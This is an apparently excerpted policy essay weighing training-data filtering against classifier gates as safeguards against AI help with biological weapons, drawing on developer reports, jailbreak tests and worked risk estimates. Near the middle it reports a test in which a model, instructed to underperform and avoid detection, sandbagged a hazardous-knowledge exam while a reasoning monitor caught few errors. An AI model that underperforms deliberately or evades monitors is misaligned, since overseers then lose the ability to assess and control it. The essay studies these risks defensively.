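Ordinary tests would not reveal it either. In *ICCU* (2026), Pan and Wang built a gate from the material that defines what a model should unlearn. It flagged about 96 percent of the questions in a hazardous-biology benchmark, while a guard working from a general instruction flagged 40 to 47 percent. But the gate's rules came from the same benchmark as the test, so the result applies only to hazards that the benchmark covers. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) reports a somewhat harder test, in which unlearning worked about as well on 122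 questions withheld as too sensitive to publish as it did on the public ones. But both sets of questions were written through the same process, so they probably had the same omissions.

Marshall and colleagues intend their list of hazards to guide both what developers exclude from training data and what models refuse. One carefully made list is probably better than two careless ones, and a common standard lets outsiders compare companies. But neither layer would cover a hazard that the list omits.

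Their results suggest how large an omission can be. Most of the 52 models answered every question on one theme, which the researchers keep anonymous for safety. That theme accounted for 42 to 45 percent of the hazardous questions that the four most cautious models answered. Some developers may have decided that the theme was not dangerous enough to block. If they had filtered their training data by the same judgement, their models would still have the knowledge.

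To see what separate lists could change, suppose each list omits 2 percent of hazardous requests. Suppose also that the filtered model usefully answers 80 percent of the requests its filter's list omits and 20 percent of the rest, while the gate admits every request its own list omits and 5 percent of the rest. Apart from these omissions, the two layers fail independently.

| | One shared list | Two lists with different gaps |
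|---|---|---|
| Joint failure rate over all hazardous requests | 2.6% | 1.4% |
| Joint failure rate for an attacker who finds the worst gap | 80% | 20% |

A test with requests drawn from the shared list would show a joint failure rate of 1 percent and miss the problem.

Separate teams might still produce lists with the same gaps. The models with the common blind spot came from ten developers, and Knight and Leveson's students made the same mistakes at two universities. Teams that read the same papers and consult the same experts will probably overlook some of the same hazards. A developer could give the teams different starting points, such as the biology of known pathogens for one and the steps an attacker would have to complete for the other. Having different experts label the examples for the filter and the gate would also help, because one group might catch a borderline document that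 the other wrongly calls harmless.

The developer should then compare the two lists and consider using the combined list for both layers. In the example, this would close both gaps and reduce the joint failure rate to 1 percent. It would also delete more useful text and block more legitimate questions. Any hazard that both teams overlooked would still get through, so the people who test the assembled system should write their requests from a third list, without seeing the other two.

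## What developers report and whether removal adds to a gate

Anthropic and OpenAI treat their strongest models as able to help a novice make a known biological weapon, and they rely mainly on safeguards around the models to prevent this. They say much less about what they remove from the training data. An Anthropic employee has explained publicly why the company decided against relying on removal, and *Deep Ignorance*'s lead author has questioned the evidence behind that decision.

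### What the two companies rely on

According to Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5, which the company offers to the general public. Anthropic gives direct access to a later version, Mythos 5.1, only to people and organisations it has vetted. It places Mythos 5.1 in its CB-1 category, for models that could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It judges, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2, the category for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons.

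Anthropic therefore makes a safeguard claim about known weapons and an inability claim about new ones. The inability claim is getting harder to defend. Anthropic called its judgement on Mythos 5 much less clear than for earlier models, and said that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". To support the inability claim through removal, a filter would have to remove the science that an expert would use to design a new weapon, because there are no instructions for that weapon to delete yet.

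Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a classifier gate that passes flagged biology requests to Claude Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. But Anthropic puts Opus 5 in the CB-1 category too, so flagged requests still reach a model with hazardous knowledge, and safety then depends on that model's own safeguards.

A filtered model would be a safer fallback, but it would reduce risk only for requests that the gate catches. Suppose the gate misses 5 percent of hazardous requests, and the fallback model usefully answers 10 percent of those passed to it. Users get useful answers to 14.5 percent of all hazardous requests. If filtering cut the fallback's rate to 2 percent, the total would fall to 6.9 percent. The total could not fall below 5 percent, because the requests that the gate misses go to the unfiltered model.

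Anthropic's February 2026 risk report mentions that the company removes some data. However, Anthropic's argument about known weapons relies mainly on the gate, because the company still places its models in CB-1 after that removal.

OpenAI's position is similar. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates the model High for biology and chemistry, the company's threshold for meaningful help to novices. For its general products, OpenAI writes that "we rely on refusals, blocks, and bans to create meaningful friction". It worries less about a single answer that gets past one layer, because it expects an attacker to need repeated help tailored to their own problems.

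In the card, OpenAI describes filtering the training data to reduce personal information. In a summary of the training data for European regulators, it says that it "curated and filtered" the text "for quality and safety". OpenAI does not say in either description whether it removed documents about weapons. In the past, it has described filtering such material from the training data of GPT-4o and its open-weight gpt-oss models.

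Whatever OpenAI removed, Astra still scored 84.8 percent on 400 questions from WMDP, the benchmark of hazardous knowledge that the filtering experiments used. By the same rough calculation as before, it could answer about 80 percent of them without guessing, compared with 24 percent for the unfiltered model in *Deep Ignorance*. The comparison is loose because WMDP also covers chemistry and hacking.

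### What the published tests measure

OpenAI tested Astra's resistance to jailbreaks by attacking it without its production classifiers. One test used a fixed set of prompts about biology, violence and hacking that other models had written to defeat OpenAI's earlier systems. Half the prompts came from an attacker not used in Astra's training. In another test, attackers could read each answer and adapt over several turns, and Astra passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any allowed attempt.

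This second design suits the problem of a persistent attacker. OpenAI says that classifiers make it much harder for users to get harmful help, but both tests measure the model's training to refuse, so they do not show how much the classifiers add.

Anthropic's figures for Fable 5 concern the opposite error, blocking harmless requests. It launched the model with a classifier that blocked almost all biology requests, including many that were very likely harmless. Over several weeks it rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked experts for comments, and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, this cut the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85 percent. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests and research with both good and bad uses, but it doesn't give a miss rate.

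Outsiders have attacked complete services. Timm and colleagues failed to find a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, while AISI succeeded against every system it tested. These results are compatible because AISI used experts who could invent new techniques. Neither result shows what share of hazardous requests a gate misses.

OpenAI's method for measuring capability could also hide the effect of removal. Because Astra refuses many biology questions, the company reports a second score that counts each refusal as a correct answer. On a 60-question exam about practical laboratory knowledge, this raises Astra's score from 63 to 90 percent. The precaution is sensible when a model might know the answers it refuses to give, but a filtered model that refused the same questions would get credit for answers it didn't know. To measure removal, a developer would have to test a version of the model that doesn't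 refuse.

A low score is evidence of missing knowledge only if the model is trying to answer. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on the WMDP questions, its score fell to 68.9 percent. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its written reasoning caught fewer than 11 percent of the deliberate errors. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that chose to underperform. Astra was following instructions, so the test isn't evidence that it would underperform without them. Still, a developer who claims that removal worked on such a capable model should support the exam results with other evidence, such as how quickly the knowledge returns after a little fine-tuning.

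### Why Anthropic decided against relying on filtering

Jerry Wei, who works on misuse safeguards at Anthropic (and is not the Wei who studied Evo 2), gave the company's reasons in a post on X in 2026. He began by saying that filtering is attractive because a developer wouldn't have to worry about jailbreaks or stolen weights if a model knew little about a dangerous subject, and few other safeguards offer that.

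But Anthropic found that removing only material directly related to chemical and biological weapons had fairly small effects on what its models could do in those fields. Removing more gave mixed results. Wei thought further research could have improved these results, but probably only by deleting so much biology and chemistry that the models would become much less useful for science. He also expected filtering to lose value as models use tools to do their own research. Anthropic had tried to filter for this as well and found that it gave too little assurance. He thought classifiers provide strong protection, adapt to different threats and are easy to update when somebody finds a new jailbreak.

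Wei limited the argument to chemical and biological weapons. He thought filtering might still be worthwhile for subjects with few legitimate uses.

Kyle O'Brien, speaking for himself, welcomed the account but wanted more evidence before anyone drew a conclusion for or against filtering. Wei hadn't said whether Anthropic used a simple list of banned terms or a filter with several stages, or how much neighbouring knowledge the model lost with each version. It was also unclear whether the tests resembled textbook exams or realistic tasks with tools, and whether Anthropic had run all the experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones.

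O'Brien also asked what Anthropic had put in place of the deleted documents. In experiments by O'Brien and colleagues, adding extra copies of ordinary biology texts prevented most of the damage to harmless knowledge. A developer that deleted documents without replacing them might therefore overestimate how much filtering harms a model's scientific knowledge.

Some of the disagreement may be about how to describe similar results. In the study by Chen and colleagues, filtering removed a third of the above-chance score, but that was a drop of only 2.9 percentage points, which someone deciding whether to release a model could fairly call small. Wei may also have had later, unpublished experiments in mind.

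The main unresolved issue is whether filtering works as well on larger models. O'Brien's better results come from models with about 7 billion parameters, which knew little about the subject even without filtering. A model as capable as Astra may be able to work out much of what a filter removes. O'Brien said that his group wanted to study how filtering's effects change with model size but lacked the computing power. One participant in the discussion estimated that a training run like those in *Deep Ignorance* costs about $20,000, which a large company could easily afford to repeat at several sizes. Until somebody publishes such a study, Wei's judgement is the better guide to Anthropic's models because he has seen the company's results, but it is weak evidence about what a more careful filter could achieve.

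### What each layer costs science

In the argument about usefulness, Wei compares removal with a gate that lets scientists keep working. But in August 2026, Anthropic's gate on Fable 5 still sent questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model, and Anthropic said that Fable 5 was therefore not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. For an ordinary user with a question in one of these fields, a broad gate and a broad filter differed little in practice.

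The same knowledge can have both dangerous and beneficial uses, so neither a training filter nor a classifier can easily block one use while allowing the other. Vaccine makers, for example, sometimes have to grow the pathogen they want to prevent. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed after isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

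A gate does have the advantage of being easier to revise. Anthropic corrected many of its classifier's false alarms within weeks, whereas correcting an overly broad training-data filter would mean training the model further on the missing material. A gate can also apply different rules to different users. Anthropic doesn't need a second model for its programme that gives verified life scientists access to its models with more permissive safeguards.

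O'Brien's proposal needs a gate because the public would get a filtered model, while registered users such as biologists would get a copy trained further on the withheld material. He guessed that more than 99 percent of users would need only the filtered model, which might be useful up to about the first year of a doctorate.

The more the gate already blocks, the less scientific help the public loses when the public model is also filtered. If the gate blocks all of virology, filtering virology out of the training data takes away little more. But filtering can also weaken answers that the gate would allow. A doctor's question about an infected patient might pass the classifier and then get a worse answer because the model was trained on less text about viruses. A developer could estimate this loss by comparing how a filtered and an unfiltered model answer clinicians' questions behind the same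 gate.

The two layers also differ in cost. Anthropic's chief executive has said that classifiers for biological weapons cost about 5 percent of what the company spends on running its models, and this cost continues for as long as the company offers the service. In *Deep Ignorance*, filtering added less than 1 percent to the computing needed for training. Maintaining a second model for scientists would cost extra.

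### Whether a good gate makes removal redundant

Another participant in the discussion of Wei's post took his point about tools further. Even if a filter worked perfectly and the model knew nothing dangerous, the model could still find dangerous material with a search tool or read it in the prompt. The developer would therefore need a safeguard that stops the model from using the material, and the participant asked why the developer would still need the filter if that safeguard worked.

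The argument assumes that a gate which stops requests with supplied text will also stop requests without it. That may be wrong, because a hazardous paper in the prompt gives the classifier much more to detect than a short question does. Suppose, as an invented example, that the gate misses 5 percent of plain questions and the filtered model can usefully answer a fifth of those. With or without filtering, the model can answer any request that comes with the right text. An attacker who has the text can either supply it or ask a plain question, and uses whichever works more often.

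| Gate misses on requests with supplied text | Attacker's success per request, unfiltered model | Attacker's success per request, filtered model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 1% |
| 3% | 5% | 3% |
| 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% |

In the top row, the gate is excellent at stopping supplied text, but removal still cuts the attacker's success by four fifths because it forces the attacker to supply the text, which the gate detects best. In the bottom two rows, the redundancy argument is right, at least for attackers who have the text. Removal helps against them only if the gate misses supplied text less often than it misses plain questions.

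The realistic row probably depends on the form of the text. A paper in plain prose probably belongs near the top of the table, and a file of genetic sequences, or a search result that the gate never reads, near the bottom. Testers could find out which row fits a particular gate by sending it the same hazardous questions with and without the relevant papers.

Attackers who don't have the text gain less. They have to know that it exists, find it and recognise it as the right one. A capable agent with a search tool might do all of this for them, so Wei's point about tools is the most serious objection to removal. A model might also work out the missing knowledge without any tool, since people once did. Both objections grow stronger as models improve. But either way, the model has to do more work in searches or written reasoning that a monitor could inspect.

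### What removal still adds

The case for removal is stronger when the gate has failed or is absent, as it is after someone steals the weights. However, the groups most able to steal weights from a well-defended company are also the most able to undo the removal by fine-tuning. Removal would help more if the stolen weights later spread to less skilled people, though anyone who had restored the knowledge could share that version too.

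O'Brien's proposal would limit this benefit, because the developer would still hold the weights of the specialist model, and a thief would prefer those. The developer could run that model in fewer places and under tighter security, which should be easier if fewer than 1 percent of customers use it. OpenAI already relies on security, and says it encrypts the stored copies of Astra and restricts who can access them.

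O'Brien thinks developers of open-weight models still need methods such as filtering, and his argument for this doesn't depend on theft. He thinks the debate over scientific usefulness is reasonable for hosted models only because they have other safeguards.

Removing knowledge from a hosted model also reduces the harm when its gate fails or is off, unless users supply the missing knowledge. Anthropic's gate, for example, was reportedly off for contractors' chats.

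Finally, removal can increase the effort an attacker needs, which matters for a developer that relies on catching attackers over time. Suppose an attacker needs 20 useful exchanges with an unfiltered model but 50 with a filtered one, because its answers are worse. If each exchange carries an independent 5 percent chance of getting the account banned, the attacker has a 36 percent chance of finishing before a ban with the unfiltered model and an 8 percent chance with the filtered one. Opening new accounts would reduce the difference.

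McPhillips (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, reports that Anthropic blocked multiple accounts whose use of its models could have supported bioweapons development. These blocks show that monitoring catches some suspicious users, but not how many it misses.

Reducing harm after a gate fails seems the most dependable of these benefits for a hosted model. It applies even if nobody steals the model, and it works against any attacker who hasn't found the missing material. The benefit against thieves depends heavily on who they are, and the benefit from added effort could disappear if a search tool quickly supplies what was removed.

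### Reliance on gates in November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. In an essay quoted by Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Amodei says the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The company separately delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that no specific incident prompted that decision.

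The pause on releases supports part of Wei's case, because Anthropic can improve a classifier while it holds back a finished model, which it couldn't do with a training filter. But the pause complicates another part, because a gate that is easy to update may still not be ready when the model is. If a company relies on one layer and that layer isn't ready, it has to delay the release or accept more risk.

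Removal might have shortened the wait by making the model less dangerous when its gate fails, so that a weaker gate would be enough. That depends on which misuse the classifiers were failing to catch, and the passage Johnson quotes doesn't specify. If the problem was hacking, filtering out biology would not have helped. Removing knowledge of hacking would probably also be harder than removing knowledge of biology, because much of it overlaps with ordinary programming, one of the main things customers pay for.

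Amodei's stated reason for the pause concerns only the classifiers. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published the same month, describes keeping models in sandboxes (isolated environments) during research, testing their alignment and monitoring their behaviour when staff use them, and protecting against misuse and misalignment after release. OpenAI's summary of its approach lists model alignment, sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring, but not knowledge removal.

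OpenAI's guidelines for safety cases, published in September, address how a model behaves during training rather than how people might misuse it. The company proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of incidents in which a model misbehaves. Unlike a case about behaviour during training, a case about misuse needs an estimate of how much the model would help a person make a weapon. To get credit for removal, a developer would have to show how much filtering the model lowers that estimate when the gate is already in place.
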